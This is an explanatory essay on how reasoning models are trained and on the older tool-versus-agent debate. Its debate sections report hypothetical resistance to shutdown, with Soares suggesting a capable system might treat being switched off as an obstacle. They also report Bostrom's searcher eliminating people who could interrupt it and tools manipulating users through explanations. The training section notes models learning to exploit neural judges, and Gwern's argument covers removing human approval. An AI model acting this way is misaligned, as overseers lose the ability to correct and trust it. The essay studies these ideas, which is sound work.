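# How well reasoning models plan, play strategic games and forecast events

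## What reasoning models are, and the different abilities called planning

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The current wave began with an early version of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Developers first trained such models mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. People now also use them to draw up plans, play games against opponents and estimate the probability of election results and wars. Whether the training made the models better at any of these tasks is an empirical question. It matters because of an old dispute over whether an AI could be very useful while only answering questions or displaying options, or would have to plan towards outcomes in the world.

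The word "planning" covers at least four abilities, and a model or a person can be good at one and poor at another.

### How developers make a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as a pretrained language model, a neural network whose developers have adjusted its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token") well across an enormous body of text. To produce an answer, a program randomly draws a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same model can therefore make sixteen different attempts at the same problem, some right and some wrong, and the training that turns it into a reasoning model depends on this variation.

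The chain of thought is the text a model writes between the problem and its answer, and it predates reasoning models. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces it to a May 2022 paper on prompting models to "think step by step", and suggests seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. Reinforcement learning goes further than prompting by changing the model's weights, so that the model more often produces the kinds of steps that tend to lead to right answers.

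Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and stated its objective in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\,v(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a problem, y is an attempt at it, and π_θ is the model with its current weights θ. The function v is the checking program, which returns a fixed positive number (10 in their runs) if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes moving away from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength of that penalty. Training therefore adjusts the weights to make correct answers as likely as possible without damaging what the model could already do. The reward depends only on the answer, so an attempt that reaches the right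 number through confused reasoning gets the same reward as an elegant one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in unusual detail how a developer can turn right-or-wrong marks into changes in a model's weights. For each question, the system sampled 16 attempts and scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If only one of the 16 attempts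 had been right, it would have scored +3.87, so the update gives a rare success much more weight.

Three things follow from this arithmetic.

*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that every token in an attempt receives the same score, whether or not it helped. Good habits emerge only because, over a great many attempts, they appear more often in the successful ones.

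The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, because each attempt's score is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. Developers therefore want problems that the model sometimes solves. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and training-data start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that the model should solve a problem at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

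Reinforcement learning can only work if the pretrained model sometimes produces right answers. DeepSeek says its base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Training makes right answers more frequent, and it can move on to harder problems as the model starts to solve some of them.

The amplification can be large. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from the pretrained model, without worked examples written by people. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer throughout, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and it began to check its work, backtrack and start again. At one point it suddenly began using the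 word "wait" much more often. The reward alone does not guarantee such a large gain. Lambert and colleagues applied theirs to a small model that had already been through two other kinds of fine-tuning, and its score on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Their larger model did not improve on that set, probably because it already scored 93.5%.

These chains need to be read with care. R1-Zero's were hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on several thousand chains that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person. The company warns that the vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and is no sign of human-like intelligence. OpenAI has kept o1's raw chains from users and shown them a summary that the model writes. One outside account, *o1 a technical primer*, describes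 the chain as an implicit search, in which the model tries different approaches in text without a separate search program. That is a reasonable description of how the text looks, but we can't tell from the text whether something like search produces the answer.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate reasoning a model may, or must, produce before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, showed that accuracy on AIME rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, both the model's accuracy and the length of its attempts jumped.

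This makes results harder to compare. A score depends on the model, the effort it is given and its scaffold, which is the program around the model that supplies tools, repeated runs or other models to consult. By OpenAI's own figures, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI picked from 1,000 attempts with a separately trained scoring function. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, solved 12%. The gap between 12% and 74% is at least partly due to the model, but much of the gap between 74% and 93% comes from the method of choosing among attempts.

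### What the models practised on

Mathematics and code came first because they are easy to check and the checks are hard to cheat. For a competition problem, a short program compares the model's answer with the reference answer. For code, the computer runs the submission against test cases. DeepSeek chose such rules over a second neural network acting as judge because it had found that, in long training runs, models learn to exploit neural judges, earning high marks without doing the task. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. Mathematics was also practical because most problems require only a question and an answer, without tools or a simulated environment.

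The now-standard description of reasoning models as "trained on maths and code" is loose at best for most of them, and it doesn't fit even the two best-documented cases. Lambert and colleagues used roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints on the reply, with no code. DeepSeek's checkable data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions and at least 17,000 coding problems, but also 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Mathematics and code made up somewhat more than half of this checkable data. DeepSeek also used 66,000 general prompts, scored with learned judges, to make the model helpful and harmless. Reports that R1 does well at a puzzle should be read with the knowledge that it was trained on puzzles.

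Outsiders know less about how the leading commercial models were trained, and the training data covers a wider range. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says that the company expanded its checkable training data "from primarily math and coding data to many more domains", but does not name those domains. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news item on the launch, lists the training methods and datasets as undisclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship, says that training included reinforcement learning. OpenAI's summary of that model's training content, prepared under the EU's AI Act, describes the text as a mixture of public, partner-supplied, synthetic and human-written material. These categories are too broad to show how many planning problems or board games were included.

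Outsiders' best information about what labs train their models on comes from the people who sell the training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees described rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table, updating customer records, and finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a replica of a holiday-rental site. Some of these tasks end with an exact check. For others, a language model marks the attempt against a list of criteria, so they are "verifiable" only in a loose sense. Barber and Denain say the market remains largely hidden from the public, and that labs build tasks in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

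When a commercial reasoning model gets better at scheduling or poker, the cause might be transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improved performance on another. It might equally be that the developer trained the model on scheduling and poker. Researchers can tell these causes apart only in open experiments, where they publish the training data and can restrict it to mathematics or code.

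### Four abilities that go by one name

Take a family that is moving from Leeds to Bristol.

Part of the family's move to Bristol is working out what order to do things in. The fridge has to be off for a day before it travels, the boxes must be packed before the van is loaded, the agent won't hand over the new keys until noon on Friday, and the cat has to go last. If all the facts are fixed and known, the family needs only a sequence of steps that meets these conditions and ends with everything in Bristol. This is **classical planning**, which means finding actions that lead from a known starting state to a goal when the effects of every action are certain.

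The family also has to buy a flat, and another couple wants the same one. The right offer depends on what the other couple will bid, and their bid depends on what they expect the family to offer, so the family can't solve this problem with a schedule. **Strategic play** is choosing moves when the result depends on the choices of someone who is also trying to anticipate yours.

**Forecasting** is assigning probabilities to events, usually ones the forecaster doesn't influence. For example, someone moving house might estimate a 15% chance that the buyer of their old house will pull out before the end of June.

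**Long-run goal pursuit** means holding to an aim through a long series of actions in an open world, where the possible actions and mishaps are not listed in advance. During the four months allowed for the move to Bristol, the buyer may pull out, the removal firm may go bust or a school place may fall through. Somebody has to notice each problem, rearrange the other plans around it and keep going until everyone has moved.

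A person can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. A logistics clerk can write a flawless timetable for the move and still overpay badly for the flat because she cannot tell what the rival bidder will do. An estate agent who has watched a thousand sales may estimate very accurately how likely a sale is to collapse, yet be hopeless at packing a van. Many families who are bad at scheduling, haggling and judging the odds still manage to move because one of them keeps phoning until a van turns up.

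The four abilities are easy to confuse because the fourth, consequentialist planning, draws on the other three. This kind of planning, which is central to the old dispute, combines prediction and choice. The planner works out how each action would change the world and picks the one that brings about the target outcome. A system could be good at each component separately and still not plan this way, or do so only when someone sets it the task.

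### What each kind of test measures

Researchers usually write classical planning problems in PDDL, a formal notation that lists, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. A program steps through a proposed plan, checking each action's conditions and then whether the goal has been reached. The usual score is coverage, the number of problems in a set for which the model produced a valid plan. Of the four tests, this one is closest to the mathematics training, because the problem is fully stated, there is one solver, and the check is mechanical. It doesn't test whether the model could have written down the rules of the situation itself, which is much of the work in a real move, and it scores a remembered plan the same as a newly worked-out one.

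Win rates, or ratings calculated from wins and losses, measure performance in games. A rating is relative to the opponents, so beating weak players by a wide margin may mean little. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, since a model can lose because its strategy is poor or because it loses track of the board and attempts an illegal move. The rules of a game define winning and the possible moves, whereas people bidding for a flat partly have to find these out.

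The standard measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Forecasting is much less like mathematics training, because the answer may take months to arrive and a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. An event with a true probability of 30% still happens three times in ten. The test questions are also mostly about what will happen as things stand, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen *if* it took a particular action. A good Brier score on elections is only indirect evidence of that ability.

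Tests of long-run pursuit measure how well a model works toward a goal over a long period. In one of them, Vending-Bench, the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. xAI reported in July 2025 that its model Grok 4 finished with an average net worth of $4,694 over five runs, against $844 for the human participants. This is the developer's own figure, from very few runs, and the total doesn't show whether the profit came from good pricing, accurate guesses about demand or persistence in restocking. The testers also gave the model the business and told it to make money, so the result doesn't show whether it would adopt an aim, or keep to one, without being told.

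## The early argument that capable AI would have to plan towards outcomes

Vending-Bench doesn't show whether a model that runs a business well on request would keep to an aim nobody had given it. People were arguing about a broader version of that question more than ten years before the first reasoning models. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is the edited transcript of a phone call about the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, credited the institute above all with pointing out the problem of making such an AI "friendly". Karnofsky, a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his doubts a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Of his three main objections, the one that started this dispute was that the institute assumed, without argument, that a very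 capable AI would be an agent with goals of its own.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

As Karnofsky understood it, the institute thought somebody might build an artificial general intelligence, a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The machine would have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world, and would reshape the world to raise that number. Most such rules leave out most of what people value, so the institute wanted a theory of how to write a safe one. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the theory. He asked why anyone should build one.

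His alternative was software like Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

Karnofsky then wrote that a tool and an agent differ in one step of a program. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and other actions that also score well. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can build either one, and he thought nearly all existing software allowed this. For example, IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its best guesses and their scores.

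**Tool AI** is a proposed kind of AI that computes options and shows them to people but does not carry them out. **Oracle AI**, also a proposal, only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to his chapter, gives the pocket calculator as an example of an oracle that is already superhuman in a narrow field. A route finder fits both descriptions. The difference mattered to Karnofsky because the oracles he had read about were confined agents with utility functions and perhaps a reason to escape, while his tool had no utility function.

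Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. Much of his reply concerned the step of showing the answer to a person, which sounds harmless. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, no human can check by inspection that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. The designers might therefore tell the tool to prefer plans that the user will understand or approve of. The tool then has to predict people's reactions and choose its words by their effects. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the machine reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

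*Tools versus agents* makes the same objection with a different criterion. If a good summary is one that future humans would agree was good, a plan to kill everyone that is summarised as "cure all humans" could rank first, depending on how the programmers define agreement. The objection applies even if the tool develops no goals of its own, because "explain this well" is itself an outcome that a program can reach in ways nobody intended.

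### What counts as consequentialist planning

Both sides kept referring to a process that neither had defined precisely. In a blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted Yudkowsky's later wording, that "consequentialist means-end reasoning" can find the means to any freely chosen end. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

**Consequentialist planning**, or choosing actions for their predicted effects on the world, has an exact form. The planner picks

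$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_{o}P(o\mid a,D)\,U(o)$$

where A is the set of actions it considers, P(o | a, D) is its estimate, from data D, of the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) says how well that outcome fits the target. A real planner can only approximate this. It can skip most of the actions and guess at many of the probabilities, provided that it picks the action *because of* what it predicts. Carrying out the action is not part of the definition, so a tool in Karnofsky's sense can be a consequentialist planner.

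Suppose the family from Leeds sets off at eight and can choose between two routes to Bristol. The motorway takes 230 minutes with probability 0.8 and 330 minutes with probability 0.2, an average of 250. The back road always takes 245, so a planner that minimizes average time picks it. If the family must arrive by noon, 240 minutes after leaving, the motorway succeeds 80% of the time and the back road never does. Given that target, the same planner picks the motorway without any new information about the roads, which is what Yudkowsky meant by a free choice of end.

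A route finder therefore passes the test, but only within a very narrow domain. It compares possible routes by their predicted results, but not ways of influencing the driver.

A simple thermostat does not plan towards an outcome. It switches the heating on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C, so the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. It predicts nothing, although from outside it appears to be pursuing 20°C. A controller that simulated several heating schedules and chose the cheapest one that warmed the house by seven o'clock would be planning.

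A chess engine also counts as planning towards an outcome, because it tries out moves, predicts the replies and picks the line that looks most likely to win. It chooses only among legal moves, so it never considers distracting the opponent, even if that might help it win.

A forecaster who says only that a house sale has a 15% chance of collapsing is not planning, because she isn't choosing an action or aiming at an outcome. She comes closer by saying that the chance is 15% if the family does nothing and 8% if they pay for a survey, because someone else could use those figures to plan. If she announces 5% to stop the buyer from panicking, she is planning, because she chose the number for the effect it would have.

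With the definition in place, the early argument comes down to four premises:

1. Search: very useful answers to hard problems require a search over actions and their consequences.
2. Generality: the skill that solves hard technical problems is general and carries over to planning in the world.
3. Wanting: a system that searches well for ways to an outcome behaves as if it wants that outcome.
4. Competition: commercial and military rivalry turns tools into agents even where tools would do.

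The authors held these in different combinations, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

### Do useful answers require search?

Karnofsky accepted much of the search premise. He said that intelligence seemed to involve considering several actions and scoring each one before carrying any out, though he was not highly confident of this. He inferred that programmers could always make a system stop after the scoring.

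Yudkowsky thought that the search involved more than scoring a list of options. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, he wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He argued that almost all the possible arrangements of a computer's memory contain no good answer to anything, so something has to steer the machine towards the few that do, by choosing which facts to gather and which lines of thought to follow.

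Yudkowsky's 2012 example was the Rubik's cube. A program can calculate exactly what any series of turns will do, so the prediction half of the problem is solved. But there are 18 possible turns at each step and more than 10²⁵ series of 20 turns, far too many to try. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 turns, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new methods. He argued that a tool good enough to beat humanity at hard problems would have to do that kind of research itself, which is very different from scoring routes.

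In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern extends this argument to learning. Suppose a program has to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a drug becomes toxic. If it receives test results at randomly chosen doses, it needs about a thousand of them to locate the threshold to the nearest milligram. If it can choose each dose, it can test 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about ten steps. Gwern cites the general result that, for toy problems of this type, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, while an active learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). He counts many such choices as actions, including which part of an input to attend to and how long to keep computing. Reasoning models now learn to make something like that last choice through reinforcement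 learning.

Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's earlier passage vague, and thought it failed to explain why powerful optimization couldn't run in tool mode, as it does in ordinary software. He also addressed the worry about gathering information. His tool would treat its data as fixed and print a recommendation to collect more if that would help. Once it had a good record of sensible recommendations, people could let it collect certain kinds of data unsupervised.

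That answer relies on a boundary between choosing what to think about and choosing what to do to the world. Gwern denies that the boundary is sharp. He describes many layers between the core of an algorithm and the farthest part of its environment, and says that a program able to control more of those layers can do more. A defender of tool AIs can accept this and still say that choosing the next line of a proof is much safer than choosing the next patient for a trial.

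Nate Soares, who had long run the institute under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered another reason why a tool might not be able to print a plan and stop. A research programme might have 20 experiments, each with three possible results that call for different next steps. A complete plan made in advance would need about 3.5 billion branches (3²⁰), and for most of them the planner would have to work out how to rethink the biology after results that never occur. According to Soares, the only useful outputs left are a recommendation for the next step, which keeps the machine involved, or a plan that includes running a reasoner. In a discussion of Soares's 2023 post on long tasks and wanting, a critic replied that people could simply ask the tool again after each experiment. Part of the dispute about wanting is whether a machine that people consult at every step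 for years is still a tool in the relevant sense.

### Is the skill general?

In 2012 Karnofsky objected that a theory of friendliness would be useless for tool AI. Yudkowsky answered that a tool and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside, because both would need a predictive model of the world and a way to find good plans in it. He compared the objection to assuming that someone who predicts sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company.

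Bostrom gave a more economic version of the argument in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern reproduces. He thinks ordinary software, with one program per task, would not remove the need for general intelligence, because a modern economy contains too many tasks and they change before anyone could finish writing the programs. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would be far more useful, and it would have to reason and plan across different fields. The reading guide *Superintelligence 15* also records his view that people able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI.

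Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected very capable AI to arrive as a collection of separate services. *Book Review* (2019), an account of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the idea with Google Translate and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Nobody had a reason to write one AI that did both jobs, and Drexler saw no reason to expect one later. Each service would turn inputs into outputs without the goals and desires that a general agent would need to operate independently. On this view, an AI that excelled at mathematics might be useless for running a campaign or a company.

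Bostrom had already answered a simpler form of this proposal in his passage about the number and variety of tasks. His answer applies less clearly to Drexler's version, because one AI service could develop others, with people deciding which ones to commission.

The disagreement became more specific in late 2021, when Yudkowsky discussed it at length in writing with Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo thought it plausible that AI systems would become extremely good at science and mathematics before they pursued large-scale goals in the world. Yudkowsky thought that scientific work deep enough to change humanity's situation would use the same core ability as steering events in the world.

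The usual evidence for generality is that human brains, which evolved for finding food and managing rivals, later proved able to do algebra. In that case, skill spread from practical life to mathematics. With reasoning models, we can test whether skill also spreads from mathematics to practical life, which we can't infer from the human example.

### Does a good searcher behave as if it wants something?

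Soares stated the wanting premise most fully in the 2023 post. He defined wanting purely by behaviour, so that a system wants an outcome to the extent that it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it threw out the oranges somebody had put in it and went to the pantry for apples.

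Wanting, in Soares's sense, is different from consequentialist planning, since a route finder plans but wants almost nothing. A thermostat wants 20 degrees very slightly, because it can compensate for an open window but can't respond to being unplugged.

He argued that a system able to complete long, difficult tasks would also want things, in the sense that it would find a way round each obstacle and return to its target. Any project that takes months meets repeated setbacks, and a system that took up a new aim after each one would not finish. He thought this connection was nearly a tautology. He also claimed, while admitting that he gave even less argument for it, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. A machine that is good at overcoming obstacles and has the wrong target might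 treat its developers' attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

Bostrom had reached a similar worry in 2014 by considering how a program searches for a solution. In another passage that Gwern reproduces, a program sophisticated enough to plan its own search finds an unorthodox plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt. Bostrom thought that if software needs such powerful internal planning, it would be better to design it openly as an agent, so that programmers could see which criteria would determine its output. *Tools want to become agents* argues for the same conclusion more simply. A tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources will take into account that they include an unusually clever AI, so the best plan may be to use that AI as an agent.

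Karnofsky thought the argument began with a category error. A program that computes the best action and displays it has not been instructed to bring anything about, so the word "want" does not describe anything in it. In 2021 Ngo pursued a related idea, that a system might work out hypothetically how to reach a goal without pursuing it. Yudkowsky replied that calling the planning hypothetical removes little of the danger, because the danger lies mostly in the plan and in the search that produced it. Having a person carry out the plan does not make it safe if it is too complicated for that person to understand.

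Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the sharpest objection to Soares in the discussion of the post. He argued that a system that is good at saying which action would produce the most X may be equally good at saying which would produce the most Y. People could then control what the system "wants" by changing the question, whereas the case for danger depends on their lacking that control. Christiano also accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". A language model told to achieve something will already suggest ways round obstacles, so it wants things in the weak sense, but this doesn't show whether it would resist correction.

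Another critic described how a developer might use an AI with only short-term concerns for long projects. The AI works for six months, and a person rewards each hour's actions according to how promising they look. The person keeps the six-month goal in mind, much as a manager directs an employee toward goals the employee may not care about. The critic conceded that this might greatly reduce performance.

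A defender of Soares answered that such a system would still count as wanting things by the post's definition. The defender considered it a separate question whether people could see and choose what the system wanted, and was hopeful about that as long as developers could read and trust its intermediate reasoning. The critic agreed that heavy reinforcement learning could weaken that control. This defence makes it easier to accept that capable AI would want things, but concluding that the AI would be dangerous also requires Soares's claim about unintended targets.

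### Does competition turn tools into agents?

The competition premise doesn't depend on any of this. A perfectly good tool might exist and nobody might use it as one.

Gwern's economic argument begins with the delay that human approval adds. If a computer takes five minutes to reach a decision and a person takes five more to approve it, making the computer a hundred times faster only cuts the total from 10 minutes to 5.05. Without the person, the faster computer would take three seconds per decision. The better the computer gets, the more its owner loses by requiring human approval. In his example, a high-speed trading firm can't accept that loss, even though removing the person makes failures harder to catch.

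People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's decisions. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players consult engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the engine proposed moves and the human picked among them. From around 2007, by his account, wins came increasingly from exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, and people were mostly left to prepare openings.

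Gwern also argues that agents should match tools even at answering questions. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. He acknowledges that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and that systems with more freedom to act can need much more computation to train. Regulation or fear of rare disasters may also slow the shift to agents, he says, but he expects the pressure to build them to remain.

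Karnofsky had already heard the argument that people would race to build agents to gain power, and he didn't deny it. He said that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to use a theory of friendliness, and that the sensible response was security against such people. He also thought that tools were the normal form of software. Yudkowsky disagreed, pointing out that cars adjust their fuel mix and computers reassign memory without asking anyone, and that factory robots move by themselves instead of suggesting movements to a person. He said the software people notice is the kind that advises them. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a pure tool, since millions of drivers change the traffic by following its directions, and they send back data that Google can use to increase usage.

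Drexler instead predicted, in Gwern's summary, that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. He still took concerns about agents seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, which disagrees with him, quotes him as saying that the importance of these concerns is "assumed, not debated" in his work. A later reply to Gwern proposed that very large models trained to predict fixed data would supply most of the intelligence and agents would use it.

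*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has since stated the premise as a claim about the present. It says that the labs are trying to make their AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, and that AIs trained to be more effective "tend to get more driven". The second claim is the wanting premise again, and it could be false even if every lab were selling agents.

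### What the premises predict about a model trained on mathematics and code

None of these authors was writing about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the expectations below are inferences from what they argued.

If hard problems require search, a model rewarded only for right answers should learn to search, because nothing else would earn the reward. It should then get better at finding valid plans in fully described worlds, and it should keep most of that improvement on problems too new or too long to have memorized. The premise would look weaker if a model became strong at mathematics but still struggled to put a few dozen simple actions in order, or if its plans stopped working once familiar names were removed from the problem. Success at planning would support only a modest version of the premise, because the moves in a proof are steps of reasoning and change nothing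 outside the proof. Someone could accept that mathematics requires search and still doubt that it requires search over actions in the world.

The riskiest prediction comes from the generality premise, which implies that training on mathematics and code alone should improve play against opponents and forecasts of real events. Drexler's picture suggests uneven gains that depend on what the developers chose to train. Strong results from a commercial model can't show which view is right, because outsiders don't know what it was trained on. Yudkowsky's version could survive a failure of transfer, since he was talking about problems much harder than school competitions and could say that today's models haven't reached the depth at which the skills merge.

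Scores on planning, games and forecasting are only indirect evidence about the wanting premise. If the premise is right, models will more often work around obstacles to a target as they succeed at longer and less predictable tasks. If Soares's further claim is also right, some of those obstacles will have been put there by the models' overseers, and some of the targets will be ones that nobody chose. A model that completed months of difficult work, changed course whenever its instructions changed, and stopped when told to would be evidence against the premise. A model that solves olympiad problems and shows no sign of wanting anything is weak evidence either way, because a proof that takes a few minutes involves few of the surprises on which the argument depends.

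The competition premise implies that a lab whose model is good at mathematical reasoning will soon train it to use software and carry out errands, and that customers will remove approval steps as errors become rarer. The premise would be doubtful if advisory systems kept most of the market after reliable agents were available at a similar price.

Very little of this came with dates. Karnofsky gave a probability of more than 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless, but he set no year for judging this. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky offered to show a neutral judge how any precisely specified design would go wrong. This is a challenge to designers and can't be checked against the progress of AI. Gwern predicted that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, but he didn't say how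 soon.

Soares's post gave no date either, and Christiano pressed him on this, asking which engineering project would require a system that wants things and at what point Soares would change his mind. Soares had elsewhere suggested testing for deep and original thinking by training a model only on text from before about 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do, and seeing whether it arrives at the indirect proposals that researchers made later. He expected the next generation of models to fail. A critic came closest to making a proper forecast in the discussion, giving a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels good enough to win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookshop. The critic was 85% confident that, if this happened, a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, but did not know how to measure "tool-like"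 in a way that Soares would accept.

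## Finding plans in fully described worlds: from PlanBench to competition problems

If the search premise is right, reasoning models should be better at finding plans, even when the plans are long or the problems don't use familiar names. Planning researchers have tested language models on such problems since 2022, mostly using problems about toy blocks on a table. Language models without reasoning training mostly failed. By 2026, the best reasoning model in one careful comparison solved slightly more competition problems than the best conventional planning program, although some of those problems need much less search than their size suggests.

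### States, actions and a plan checker

In a classical planning problem, a state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Anything missing from the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before anyone can take it, and effects, which are facts it adds to the list and facts it deletes. The goal is a set of facts that must be on the list at the end. In symbols, an action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to

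$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if each action is possible when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. A program called a validator can check a thousand steps almost instantly.

PDDL puts the actions in one file, the domain, and the objects, starting state and goal in another. Blocksworld, the best-known domain, has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack a block from another block, or stack it on one. In PDDL, stacking looks like this:

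```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; B on the table |
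| Unstack C from A | hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| Put down C | all three on the table |
| Pick up B | hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| Pick up A | hand holds A; B on C |
| Stack A on B | A on B on C |

The goal consists of two facts, and the shortest plan interleaves the steps toward each. The obvious approach, achieving one fact and then the other, takes more actions. If the planner starts with "A on B", it takes four actions to move C to the table and put A on B. But B can't move with A on top of it, so the planner has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, for a total of ten actions. Starting with "B on C" takes only two actions but leaves A under both other blocks. Moving A onto B then takes six more and separates B from C, and repairing that takes another six, for a total of 14. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman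 anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it.

Modern planners avoid the trap by searching. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method. The program keeps a queue of states it has reached, each with an estimate of its distance from the goal. It takes the state with the lowest estimate and generates every state that one action can reach from there. If one of them meets the goal, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the new ones to the queue. A crude estimate would be the number of goal facts still missing. With that estimate, a planner in the three-block case might well put B on C too early. The only possible action from there is to take B off again, which leads to a state the planner has already seen, so it returns to the queue and tries another state. If the number of states is finite, this method always finds a plan when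 one exists.

Planning in these worlds is hard because the number of possible states grows quickly as blocks are added. By a standard counting formula, three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, five blocks in 501 and ten in about 59 million.

### PlanBench and the models before o1

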